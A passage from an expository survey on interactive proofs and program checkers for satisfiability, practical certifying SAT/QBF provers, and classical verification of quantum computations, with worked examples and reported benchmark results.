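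The interactive proof for the permanent provides a checker. The checker plays the verifier and uses the program under test as the prover, which works because the prover only ever has to report permanents. Lund and colleagues point out that if small circuits could compute permanents, the prover could send such a circuit in a single message, and the verifier could run the rest of the protocol alone.

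Checkers also exist for all PSPACE-complete languages. Babai and colleagues extended this to languages that are complete for EXP, the class of languages decidable in time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. Their method uses two provers that can't communicate, so neither can adapt its answers to the questions the other receives. Since ordinary interactive proofs cover only PSPACE, an EXP-complete language has a checker but no interactive proof, unless PSPACE equals EXP. A checker therefore doesn't guarantee a competitive interactive proof, and satisfiability might have a checker even if unsatisfiability has no competitive proof.

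### Correcting a program's errors

Many checkers rely on self-correction, which turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. Suppose a program computes permanents of 2 × 2 matrices modulo 101 correctly for 99% of matrices, and we want the permanent of A, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). We pick a random matrix R, say with rows (2, 7) and (4, 3), and run the program on A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R. The correct answers are 40, 46 and 19. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, so these three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is 3·40 − 3·46 + 19 = 1.

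The program receives only the three matrices, not A. Each one is completely random on its own, so the program errs on it with probability at most 3%. The method works for every A, including those on which the program always fails.

Satisfiability is unlikely to allow self-correction of this kind. According to *Is Satisfiability Checkable?*, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved that if satisfiability has a non-adaptive self-corrector, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A non-adaptive corrector chooses all its questions before it sees any answers, as in the example with A. The result doesn't cover correctors that choose later questions based on earlier answers. It also doesn't rule out a checker, since there may be ways to check satisfiability without self-correction.

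### How many rounds a proof of unsatisfiability needs

Another result limits how short the conversation can be. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if every language in coNP had an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The sum-check protocol is consistent with this because it takes one round per variable.

Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapses the Exponential Hierarchy*, studied proofs that take at most a fixed power of log n rounds. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so (log n)² is about 400. If all of coNP had such proofs, the exponential hierarchy, a similar series of classes built on exponential time, would collapse to its third level.

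They first compress the conversation into two messages. The verifier then needs many more random bits, though their number still grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Repeating the shorter proof makes the chance of an error on any one input smaller than 1/2ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ inputs of length n, some string of random bits must give the right outcome on all of them. Anyone who had such a string for each input length could check unsatisfiability without tossing coins, by reading a single reply from the prover. Selman and Sengupta show that the exponential hierarchy would then collapse.

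These results hold even for honest provers with unlimited computing power, so they aren't evidence that the prover has to count. A proof that takes about n rounds and needs only a satisfiability oracle would contradict neither of them. They also don't rule out short function-restricted proofs, because they concern provers that can adapt their answers. If a cheating prover's answers are fixed in advance, spreading the questions over many rounds matters much less. For example, Jin-Yi Cai, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton showed that two provers who can't communicate can prove any language in PSPACE in a constant number of rounds.

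### Reductions that would produce a checker

Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, show that several hoped-for theorems would imply that satisfiability has a checker. One of them concerns search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy to verify, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a randomised algorithm could decide satisfiability with an oracle for such a search problem. A checker for a satisfiability program P could then work as follows:

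1. Run the randomised algorithm on the disputed formula.
2. Whenever the algorithm asks for the solution to a search problem, use P to find one bit by bit, and verify it.
3. If P fails to produce a valid solution, report that P is faulty, since a solution always exists.
4. If all the solutions are valid, trust the algorithm's verdict on the formula and compare it with P's answer.

The checker does not need P to be correct, because it tests every solution before using it. This is a special case of Richard Beigel's theorem that if two problems reduce to each other by randomised algorithms, either both have checkers or neither does. A stronger result holds for deterministic algorithms. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou observed that if one could decide satisfiability with an oracle for such a search problem, NP would equal coNP.

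A similar argument applies to one-way functions. Cryptographers would like to prove that such functions exist if P differs from NP. One way would be to show how any program that inverts a certain function could be used to decide satisfiability. It is easy to test whether a program inverts a function on most outputs, by choosing random inputs, computing their outputs and checking whether the program finds inputs that produce them. So such a reduction would again give satisfiability a checker. Mahmoody and Xiao proved this with Thomas Holenstein, including for reductions that choose their questions adaptively.

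Suppose a reduction could decide satisfiability on every formula using a program that solves it only on most formulas. This reduction would give a weaker kind of checker, which would need a few bits of advice for each input length, stating roughly what share of random formulas are satisfiable. Suppose this share is 60%. The checker runs the program on many random formulas and tests every satisfying assignment the program returns, so the only errors this test can miss are satisfiable formulas called unsatisfiable. If the program finds valid assignments for only 50% of the formulas, it is faulty. If it finds them for about 60%, it is right on most formulas, and the reduction can use it to decide the disputed formula.

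Mahmoody and Xiao take their results as a sign that such reductions will be hard to find, since finding one would answer a question that had been open for twenty years. They don't show whether satisfiability has a checker, and they note that there was no widely held belief either way.

They also describe a result by Iftach Haitner and colleagues that bears on the power of the honest prover. It concerns collision-resistant hash functions, for which finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. If a reduction could use any program that finds such pairs to decide satisfiability, then unsatisfiable formulas would have an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in randomised polynomial time with an NP oracle. An oracle for unsatisfiable formulas can replace the NP oracle, so this proof would be competitive.

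## Certificates from satisfiability solvers

Nobody knows whether the power to recognise unsatisfiable formulas is enough to prove them unsatisfiable. Users of SAT solvers, the programs that decide satisfiability in practice, face a more concrete version of this problem. Suppose a client with a laptop sends a formula to a powerful server. If the server replies "satisfiable", it can include an assignment, which the laptop can check quickly. If it replies "unsatisfiable", the client needs some other reason to believe it. Solvers can contain subtle bugs, and Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* that they run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

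The usual remedy is a certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a separate program can check. Czerner and colleagues report that certificates of unsatisfiability can take up hundreds of gigabytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of terabytes. A 200-terabyte certificate would take more than 18 days to download at one gigabit per second.

### What a certificate contains

The simplest certificates use resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains "not x", then any assignment that satisfies both also satisfies the clause made up of everything else in them. Take the formula with these four clauses:

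1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Clauses 1 and 2 give the clause (x), and clauses 3 and 4 give (not x). Together these give the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof of this kind, but for some formulas even the shortest one is exponentially long.

Most modern solvers write certificates in a more compact format called DRAT, which lists new clauses without explaining where they come from. For the formula above, the certificate only needs to list (x) and the empty clause. To confirm (x), the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x can't be false. The checker has to search for the clauses that produce this contradiction. The LRAT format removes the search by adding hints that name those clauses. In this example, from *Zero-Trust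 Formal Methods* (2026), the hint for (x) is "1, 2".

In all these formats, the checker's work grows with the length of the certificate. No format can keep certificates short for every unsatisfiable formula unless NP equals coNP.

### Keeping pace with a solver

Interactive proofs avoid long certificates, but the textbook prover is slower than a solver because it builds the whole truth table. Czerner and colleagues estimate that a prover checking ten million assignments per second could handle formulas with at most 33 variables in 20 minutes.

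Some researchers look for solver-competitive proofs, in which the honest prover is at most a polynomial factor slower than a particular solver on every formula. The sum-check protocol is competitive with a solver that fills in the whole truth table, but not with one that uses resolution, because resolution refutes some formulas with many variables in polynomial time.

Bellare and Goldwasser's competitive provers get only yes-or-no answers from an oracle. A solver-competitive prover has no oracle but can use everything the solver computed, including intermediate results that may contain information yes-or-no answers don't reveal. A solver-competitive proof of unsatisfiability would therefore not settle whether an oracle for unsatisfiable formulas is enough for a prover to convince the verifier.

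### A prover that uses decision diagrams

In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built a prover on top of a solver that uses binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests the variables in a fixed order, with one branch for 0 and one for 1 at each node, and each path ends in "true" or "false". The diagram stores identical parts only once, which can save a lot of space. For example, the truth table for the statement that an odd number of 100 variables are true has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, but the diagram has only 201 nodes because it only has to track whether the number of true variables so far is odd or even.

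The solver builds a diagram for each part of the formula, starting with single variables and combining diagrams until it has one for the whole formula. If the final diagram is just "false", the formula is unsatisfiable.

A diagram also lets the prover quickly evaluate a polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. If a node tests x, and its branches for 0 and 1 have the polynomials u and v, the node's polynomial is (1 − x)·u + x·v. For the statement that exactly one of x and y is true, this gives (1 − x)·y + x·(1 − y). At x = 5 and y = 7, the value is −58, or 43 modulo 101. The prover visits each node once, so the 100-variable example takes about 200 small calculations.

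Counting, which seems to be the main burden for the sum-check prover, is also easy with a diagram. If we set every variable to ½, the value of the polynomial is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. In the example with x and y, this is ¼ + ¼ = 2/4, and there are indeed two satisfying assignments. (Modulo 101, ½ is 51, because 2·51 = 102 = 1.)

The difficult part is combining two diagrams. When the formula joins two parts with "and", the protocol multiplies their polynomials, which produces squares such as x². As in Shen's method for quantified formulas, it then replaces x² with x, one variable at a time. The prover therefore needs many intermediate polynomials that still contain squares, and ordinary diagrams can't represent these polynomials. Couillard and colleagues noticed that the solver already produces them. If the standard algorithm for combining diagrams works downwards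 one level at a time, each unfinished diagram has finished nodes at the top and pairs of nodes still to be combined below. When we read each pair as a product, the unfinished diagram represents exactly the polynomial in which the squares of the variables processed so far have been replaced, so the prover only has to record these stages.

If the solver takes time T, the prover can answer all the verifier's questions in time proportional to T, provided it stores and reuses partial results. The verifier's time is proportional to n² times the size of the formula, although the diagrams can be exponentially larger than the formula.

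Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96 of them. CAQE, a leading solver that doesn't produce certificates, solved 98. Of two solvers that do produce them, DepQBF solved 87 and PGBDDQ solved 91. Running the protocol took blic about 2.8 times as long as finding the answer. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was never above 10⁻⁸·⁹, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

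They also compared blic with PGBDDQ on formulas that describe a game of placing dominoes. These are the results for the largest game, in the version where the formula is true:

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and certifying | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data for the verifier | 132 MiB | 7.3 GiB |
| Verifying | 0.95 seconds | 86 minutes |

Part of the difference in speed arises because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which is slower than blic's C++. The choice of formulas also favours solvers based on diagrams. Couillard and colleagues left out another part of the competition because its formulas have many variables, and these solvers perform poorly on them without further optimisation.

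In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) extend the method to model checking, which tests whether a design, such as a circuit, meets its specification. They report that their prover takes between 1 and 2.8 times as long as their solver. When the prover was limited to 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. However, their program was on average almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't certify its answers this way.

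### Turning solver steps into operations on polynomials

No modern SAT solver relies on decision diagrams. As a step towards the methods these solvers use, Czerner and colleagues designed a proof that is competitive with the Davis-Putnam procedure, a resolution method from 1960.

The procedure removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", and then deletes the original clauses that contain either. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. The procedure then removes repetitions within clauses and any clause that contains both a variable and its negation. Once all the variables are gone, the original formula is unsatisfiable if an empty clause remains.

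For the protocol to follow the solver, each of these steps must correspond to an operation that turns the old formula's polynomial into the new formula's polynomial. The operation must also work when every variable except one has been replaced by a number, because the verifier only receives polynomials in one variable.

Here a polynomial value of 0 stands for "true". The usual encoding then replaces x with 1 − x and "not x" with x, and turns "or" into multiplication and "and" into addition. At any 0/1 assignment, a formula's polynomial equals the number of clauses that fail.

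This encoding doesn't work for resolution. Consider the formula (not x or not y) and (x or not z) and (not w), whose polynomial is xy + (1 − x)z + w. Removing x leaves (not y or not z) and (not w), with the polynomial yz + w. If the verifier picks y = 1, z = 0 and w = 1, the old polynomial is x + 1 and the new one is 1. If it picks y = 2, z = 1 and w = 0, the old polynomial is again x + 1 but the new one is 2, so no operation on x + 1 can give both results.

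Let A be the polynomial for the clauses containing x, with x removed from them. Let B be the polynomial for the clauses containing "not x", with "not x" removed, and let C be the polynomial for all other clauses. The old formula has the polynomial A(1 − x) + Bx + C. Removing x should give AB + C, since resolution combines every clause containing x with every clause containing "not x". But the coefficient of x in the old polynomial is B − A, and the verifier can't recover A and B separately from that.

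Czerner and colleagues solve this by encoding "not x" as x³, which equals x when x is 0 or 1. The polynomial becomes Bx³ − Ax + A + C, so the verifier can read off A and B and calculate AB + C. If "not x" were encoded as x², the clean-up step would have to change the x² term from a clause that contains x twice to x, but leave the x² from a single "not x" unchanged.

In one of their examples, the solver has reduced a formula to two copies of (not z) and one copy of (z). Resolving them gives two empty clauses, so the final polynomial is 2. The protocol goes through the solver's steps in reverse:

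1. The prover claims that the final polynomial is 2. Since this isn't 0, the claim means that at least one empty clause remains.
2. For the formula before that, the prover sends 2z³ − z + 1. The verifier reads off B = 2, A = 1 and C = 0 and calculates AB + C = 2, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks z = 4 at random. The polynomial's value there is 125, which becomes the next claim.
4. The step before was a clean-up. The prover sends 2z⁶ − 3z⁴ + 3z³ + z² − 2z + 1 for the earlier formula. The verifier replaces z⁶ and z⁴ with z³, and z² with z, which gives 2z³ − z + 1 again. Its value at z = 4 is 125, so the check succeeds.

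This continues until the claim is about the original formula, which the verifier evaluates itself. All calculations are modulo a prime, and the prover has to choose one that doesn't divide the number of empty clauses. A formula with n variables takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 1,275 for 50 variables, and no polynomial has a degree above 6. The verifier never reads the formulas in between, which may be exponentially long.

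If the original formula is satisfiable, the final polynomial is 0, so a cheating prover has to start with a false claim. As in the sum-check protocol, each random number has a small chance of turning a false claim into a true one. With 50 variables and a prime near 2⁶¹, a cheating prover with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability below 10⁻¹⁴.

### How the Davis-Putnam prover performs

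Czerner and colleagues tested their program, icdp, on 108 unsatisfiable formulas from families that are difficult for many solvers. It solved 79 within 20 minutes each, and they used these 79 for their comparisons.

Running the protocol increased the prover's time by a nearly constant factor compared with running the Davis-Putnam procedure alone. The prover's memory use grew quadratically because it stores all the formulas, which the solver produces in one order and the protocol uses in reverse. It could instead keep them on disk or recompute them. In total, the verifier took about 1/10,000 of the time that DRAT-trim, a standard checker, took to check the resolution proofs.

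The Davis-Putnam procedure is slow by modern standards, however, so a proof can be competitive with this procedure and still be far too slow for practical use. The modern solver kissat was about 100,000 times faster than icdp's prover. At that ratio, a formula that kissat refutes in a hundredth of a second would take the prover about 17 minutes. Czerner and colleagues think the main reason is the procedure itself, although kissat also has better data structures and simplifies formulas before solving them.

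The verifier's advantage was smaller against kissat's DRAT certificates, roughly a factor of ten. DRAT-trim took up to 347 milliseconds to check one, while icdp's verifier never needed more than 0.2 milliseconds. These formulas are very small for a modern solver, so fixed overhead matters, and DRAT-trim spends about 40 milliseconds starting up by default. Czerner and colleagues changed a setting to reduce this to half a millisecond and also compared the times after correcting for the remaining difference.

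They didn't test LRAT certificates, because almost all modern solvers supported only DRAT, and they warn that the verifier's time advantage might disappear with LRAT. This is plausible, since Karthikeyan and colleagues report that checking LRAT certificates from the solver CaDiCaL is now faster than solving the formulas. But the LRAT checker still has to receive and read the whole certificate. LRAT certificates are also larger than DRAT ones, so interactive proofs should save even more communication over LRAT than over DRAT.

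### Proofs for clause-learning solvers

Most modern solvers learn clauses. They guess values for some variables, follow the consequences, and turn each contradiction into a new clause that rules out the guesses behind it. The Davis-Putnam protocol doesn't extend to this method because it needs the number of steps to be polynomial in the length of the formula, though each step may handle a huge number of clauses at once. A clause-learning solver may derive millions of clauses one after another, and a separate round for each would make the verifier's work as long as the certificate.

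This drawback matters less for some existing protocols, which have a different purpose. ZKUNSAT, by Ning Luo and colleagues, lets a company prove that a formula is unsatisfiable without revealing the proof, which might contain trade secrets. The prover and verifier go through every resolution step in encrypted form. With 32 GB of memory, ZKUNSAT could certify only 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 competition. Karthikeyan and colleagues increased that number by about 62% by grouping the steps into chains of 16, but the verifier's work still grows with the length of the proof.

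*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents ResCertify, a protocol that checks all the steps of a resolution proof together. It works for any resolution proof, whatever order the solver derived the clauses in. The prover numbers the clauses and encodes the whole list as one polynomial, with extra variables for the binary digits of the clause number. A proof with a million clauses needs about 20 extra variables. Two more polynomials specify which earlier clauses each new clause comes from. The condition that every new clause follows from its two predecessors then becomes a single equation between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. The verifier's running time is proportional to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the proof.

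At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial itself. It can't do that here, because the polynomials encode a resolution proof that it hasn't read. If it asked the same prover for their values, a cheating prover could make up values that fit the earlier conversation. The verifier therefore asks a second prover that can't communicate with the first.

This makes the guarantee weaker than with one prover, because a client can't check that two programs on someone else's server are independent. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend such protocols for catching mistakes, not for protecting against fraud. Their implementation also doesn't test whether the second prover's answers come from polynomials of the right form, so the client has to trust the solver on this point.

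The program finished within an hour on all but 16 of 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker for resolution proofs, and received about 1,000 times less data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat needed to find the proof, so a formula that takes picosat one minute would take the prover two and a half hours. This overhead is a constant factor, as the theory predicts, but the prover and verifier together do more work than a conventional checker, so the protocol makes sense only if the verifier's time is much more valuable than the prover's.

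Picosat is no longer among the best solvers, and ResCertify doesn't yet handle DRAT certificates. ResCertify's equation requires each new clause to follow logically from earlier ones. DRAT also allows adding a clause that doesn't follow, as long as a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. No proof with a single prover seems competitive with a clause-learning solver so far, but nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible.

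## Quantum computations checked by a classical computer

Like a laptop user who rents a SAT solver, a client who rents time on a quantum computer needs to check answers they can't compute themselves. But the client can't ask for a record of the intermediate states, because measuring a quantum computer partway through a computation disturbs it. A quantum computer may therefore be able to decide a language without being able to convince a classical computer of the answer.

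### What a quantum computer can decide

A quantum computer works on qubits. The state of n qubits assigns each of the 2ⁿ bit strings of length n an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubits produces one string, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the state. Quantum algorithms apply a sequence of gates, each acting on a few qubits, chosen so that the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel.

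For example, the Hadamard gate turns 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and turns 1 into the same combination with a minus sign in front of the 1. If we apply it twice to a 0, two paths end at 0, each contributing ½, and two end at 1, contributing ½ and −½. The contributions to 1 cancel, so a measurement always gives 0.

BQP is the class of languages that quantum computers decide in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error. A circuit with 100 Hadamard gates can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but a classical program can add up their contributions one at a time and reuse its memory. BQP therefore lies inside PSPACE, and every language in BQP has an interactive proof. In the standard proof, the honest prover has to report exact values of sums with exponentially many terms, as in the sum-check protocol. A quantum computer produces only samples, which can estimate a probability to within about 0.001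 after a million runs. Computing the exact values seems to require the ability to solve hard counting problems, which few researchers expect quantum computers to have.

Factoring is an easy exception. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of N in polynomial time, and a classical verifier can multiply them and check that each is prime. The same factors prove whether or not N has a factor between 2 and b. For most problems in BQP, nobody knows of a comparable witness.

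### The open question

Daniel Gottesman asked in 2004 whether a classical computer can verify any efficient quantum computation. Mantri (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy*, states the strictest version of this question. The verifier is classical and runs in polynomial time, the single prover runs in quantum polynomial time when honest, and the proof must be sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Nobody knows whether every language in BQP has such a proof. Showing that some language in BQP has none would also show that P differs from PSPACE.

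Some problems without obvious witnesses do have such proofs. *Interactive proofs with efficient quantum prover for recursive Fourier sampling* (McKague, 2010) gives one for a problem about nested tables, and Mantri uses a variant that is easier to describe. Each node of a tree has a secret string s, a code table and a data table. The entry at position x of the code table is 0 if the number of positions where s and x both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. The value of the node is the entry at position s of the data table. The entries of both tables are the values of smaller nodes, and only the values at the bottom of the tree are directly available.

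The obvious classical method recovers each secret s one bit at a time. If every secret had 100 bits, it would evaluate 101 smaller nodes for each node, or about ten billion over five levels. A quantum computer can query the whole code table in superposition and needs only three recursive calls per node, or 243 over five levels.

To prove a node's value, the honest prover sends s. The verifier picks three random positions in the code table, works out what s implies for them, and recursively checks those three values and the data entry at s. With five levels, this takes 4⁵ = 1,024 lookups. The code tables of two different secrets disagree in exactly half their positions, so a false secret is likely to produce false claims further down. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4, however many levels there are.

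Mantri proved that, relative to a suitable oracle, this problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy. But this approach can't cover all of BQP. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an oracle relative to which some BQP language has no interactive proof, even with an unlimited honest prover. The paper uses Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. An interactive proof for all of BQP must therefore use something beyond black-box access to functions, such as the circuit's list of gates. The 1988 oracle for coNP imposed a similar restriction, and the sum-check protocol got around it.

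### An attempt to lower the prover's power

*A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP* (Aharonov and Green, 2017) gives a protocol that works directly on the gates of a quantum circuit. The prover claims a value for the circuit's amplitude for taking the all-zero string to itself. In each round, the parties remove one gate and the verifier inserts random single-qubit operations in its place. The prover sends an 8 × 8 matrix describing the three qubits the next gate acts on, and the verifier compares it with the previous matrix. Once all the gates are gone, only single-qubit operations remain, and the verifier can calculate the amplitude on its own.

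The honest prover needs the power of a quantum computer with postselection, which can keep only the runs in which certain qubits have the desired values, however rare those runs are. Scott Aaronson showed that such machines decide exactly the languages in PP, and a PP oracle is as useful to a polynomial-time program as a #P oracle. Aharonov and Green's prover therefore still needs the power to count solutions. Their protocol shows that quantum computers with postselection can prove everything they can decide, but it doesn't show this for ordinary quantum computers.

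An ordinary quantum computer could carry out the protocol approximately, but the verifier would have to tolerate small errors, and a cheating prover can exploit that tolerance. If the claimed amplitude is wrong, the prover can spread the error evenly over the diagonal of its matrix, and the verifier's random operations then shrink the error by a constant factor on average. If the error halved each round, an initial error of 0.5 would fall below 0.001 after nine rounds, and a verifier that tolerates errors of 0.001 would accept the false claim. A prover that can count doesn't need this tolerance, because it can supply values with exponentially small errors. Aharonov and Green note that cheating provers can shrink their errors in the same way in the original proof of IP = PSPACE, and they expect a solution to need considerably new ideas.

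### Giving the verifier a small quantum device

The question becomes easier if the verifier can prepare or measure a few qubits at a time. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban (*Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations*, 2008) and Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi developed the first such protocols. They let the verifier check any language in BQP using an efficient quantum prover, and they are sound even against cheating provers with unlimited computational power.

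*Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) describes a later protocol by Broadbent that shows how the small device helps. The verifier scrambles each qubit with two secret random bits before sending it to the prover. One bit determines whether to swap 0 and 1, and the other whether to change the sign of the amplitude of 1. The prover doesn't know these bits, so each qubit looks completely random to it.

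The prover runs the circuit on the scrambled qubits, and the verifier keeps track of how each gate changes the scrambling. For example, a CNOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1. If the verifier had swapped 0 and 1 on the first qubit, they are swapped on both qubits after the gate. The verifier can track every gate this way except T gates, which it handles by sending extra qubits. At the end, it unscrambles the prover's measurement results.

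The verifier mixes real computations with tests whose results it knows in advance. The prover can't tell which are which, so if it tampers with the real computations, it also risks failing the tests. As in the proof for non-squares, soundness depends on the prover not knowing a random choice. Here the verifier hides its choice in the qubits, so it must prepare them accurately and send them to the prover.

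### Questioning two provers separately

Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed that a purely classical verifier can check every language in BQP by interacting with two quantum provers that share entangled qubits but can't communicate with each other. This again holds however much computing power cheating provers have.

The protocol builds on the CHSH game. The verifier sends one random bit, x, to one prover and another, y, to the other, and each prover replies with a bit. They win if their replies differ when x = y = 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75% of the time, for instance by always answering 0. With entanglement, they can win about 85% of the time, but only if they share a particular entangled state and measure it in essentially one way. A verifier that sees them win this often therefore knows which state they share and how they measure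 it, and can use this to direct a longer computation.

The original protocol required far too many resources to run. Holler and Natarajan estimate that a circuit with g gates would need at least g⁸¹⁹², a number with 2,467 digits even for two gates. Andrea Coladangelo and colleagues later reduced this to about g·log g. The client still has to trust that the provers don't communicate, as in the two-prover protocol for resolution proofs.

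### Mahadev's protocol

Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) gave the first protocol for all of BQP with a classical verifier and a single quantum prover. The protocol is an argument, so it is sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power. Mahadev assumes that even provers with quantum computers can't efficiently solve the learning-with-errors problem, which is to recover a secret from linear equations that each contain a small random error. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on the same problem.

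The verifier first translates the computation into a list of conditions on a quantum state, like the clauses of a formula. If the claim is true, some state comes close to satisfying the conditions, and a quantum computer can prepare it efficiently by storing all the steps of the computation in superposition. If the claim is false, every state violates the conditions noticeably more. The verifier can test the conditions by measuring each qubit in one of two ways. A standard measurement shows whether the qubit is 0 or 1. A Hadamard measurement distinguishes the equal combination of 0 and 1 with a plus sign from the one with a minus sign.

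A classical verifier can't make these measurements, so it has to get the prover to make them honestly. The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier secretly chooses a measurement for each qubit and sends the prover a pair of functions, f₀ and f₁. For a Hadamard measurement, every output y comes from one input x₀ to f₀ and one input x₁ to f₁, and finding both is infeasible without a secret key. For a standard measurement, f₀ and f₁ have no outputs in common. The prover can't tell which kind of pair it has received.
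2. The prover applies f₀ where the qubit is 0 and f₁ where it is 1, using all inputs in superposition. It measures the output y and sends it to the verifier. This is its commitment.
3. The verifier chooses at random between a test round and a Hadamard round.
4. In a test round, the prover makes a standard measurement of the qubit and the input, and sends the results b and x. The verifier checks that f_b(x) = y.
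5. In a Hadamard round, the prover makes a Hadamard measurement of both and sends the results, a bit and a string d. If the verifier wanted a standard measurement, it ignores them and uses its key to find out whether y came from f₀ or f₁. Otherwise, it flips the bit if x₀ and x₁ differ in an odd number of the positions where d has a 1.

For example, suppose the two inputs are 011 and 110, which differ in the first and third positions. The verifier flips the bit if the prover sends d = 100 but not if the prover sends d = 101.

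A Hadamard measurement is possible because y doesn't reveal whether the qubit is 0 or 1, so both possibilities remain in superposition, one attached to x₀ and the other to x₁. The correction in step 5 undoes the effect of the attached inputs. The prover doesn't know both inputs and can't work out whether the verifier will flip the bit, so it can't choose the corrected result. Mahadev proved that if a prover always passes the test rounds, no efficient quantum computer can distinguish the recorded results from honest measurements of some quantum state that an efficient quantum computer could prepare. The verifier can then check whether that state meets the conditions.

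*Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) bounds the chance of accepting a false claim in a single run at about 3/4, and twenty runs in a row reduce the bound to about 0.3%. A cheating prover has to answer during the conversation, so an algorithm for learning with errors found later wouldn't undermine a completed check. A limit on the cheater's memory may also be able to replace the assumption that learning with errors is hard, as *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) proposes.

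### Cheaper protocols

Mahadev's protocol needs resources proportional to g³ for a circuit with g gates, so a million gates gives a factor of 10¹⁸. Holler and Natarajan attribute this growth to translating the computation into conditions on a state, because the gap between true and false claims shrinks as computations get longer. In 2022, Jiayu Zhang found a protocol whose resource use grows linearly for a different model of quantum computing, but converting an ordinary circuit to that model can increase its size by a polynomial factor.

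Holler and Natarajan combined all three approaches so that the resources needed grow nearly linearly with the size of an ordinary circuit. They start with a game for two provers and have a single prover play both parts. The verifier encrypts the first player's question so that the prover can compute an answer without decrypting it, then asks the second player's question openly. The prover can't use the first question when it answers the second, so the encryption has much the same effect as keeping two provers apart. The verifier uses such games to get the prover to prepare the random qubits that Broadbent's protocol needs, without the prover learning which ones it holds. The verifier and prover then run Broadbent's protocol, and the verifier doesn't need a quantum device.

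| Protocol | Quantum provers | Cost for g gates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani | 2 | at least g⁸¹⁹² | provers can't communicate |
| Coladangelo and colleagues | 2 | g·log g | provers can't communicate |
| Mahadev | 1 | g³ | learning with errors is hard |
| Zhang | 1 | g, in a different model | the same, plus an idealised hash function |
| Holler and Natarajan | 1 | g times a power of log g | learning with errors is hard |

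The figures for a single prover leave out a factor that depends on the desired level of security. The number of rounds in Holler and Natarajan's protocol grows with the number of layers of T gates, while Mahadev's protocol takes two rounds. *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) gives a version of Mahadev's protocol in which the verifier does less work.

Current quantum computers are too small to run these methods at a useful scale. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) estimates that even cryptographic tests which only show that a device is quantum need about as many qubits and operations as factoring does.

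### How experimenters check claims of quantum advantage

Experimenters have claimed quantum advantage without using any of these protocols. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer did something no existing classical computer could do in a reasonable time. Most of these claims involve random circuit sampling, in which the quantum computer runs a randomly chosen circuit many times and returns the measured strings. The task is to produce strings with the right probabilities, so there is no single answer to check.

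Experimenters usually score the strings by cross-entropy. They compute the ideal probability of each string, take the average, multiply it by 2ⁿ and subtract 1. Suppose the four possible outputs of a two-qubit circuit have probabilities ½, ¼, ¼ and 0. A perfect device returns strings with an average probability of 3/8 and scores 4·3/8 − 1 = 0.5, while random guessing scores 0. For large random circuits, a perfect device scores about 1.

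But computing the score requires simulating the circuit, which is supposed to be infeasible. Hangleiter describes how experimenters instead estimated the score by extrapolating from smaller circuits or from circuits whose structure makes them easier to simulate. A team at the company Quantinuum also ran circuits backwards on the quantum computer and measured how often it returned to its starting state.

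In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to do a task that, by the best available estimate, would have taken a classical computer 10,000 years. Classical programs matched its samples within two years and can now do so in minutes. Their results also confirmed Google's estimate of the processor's score. According to Hangleiter, nobody has simulated the later, larger random-circuit experiments, although simulating a 2021 experiment in China seems feasible.

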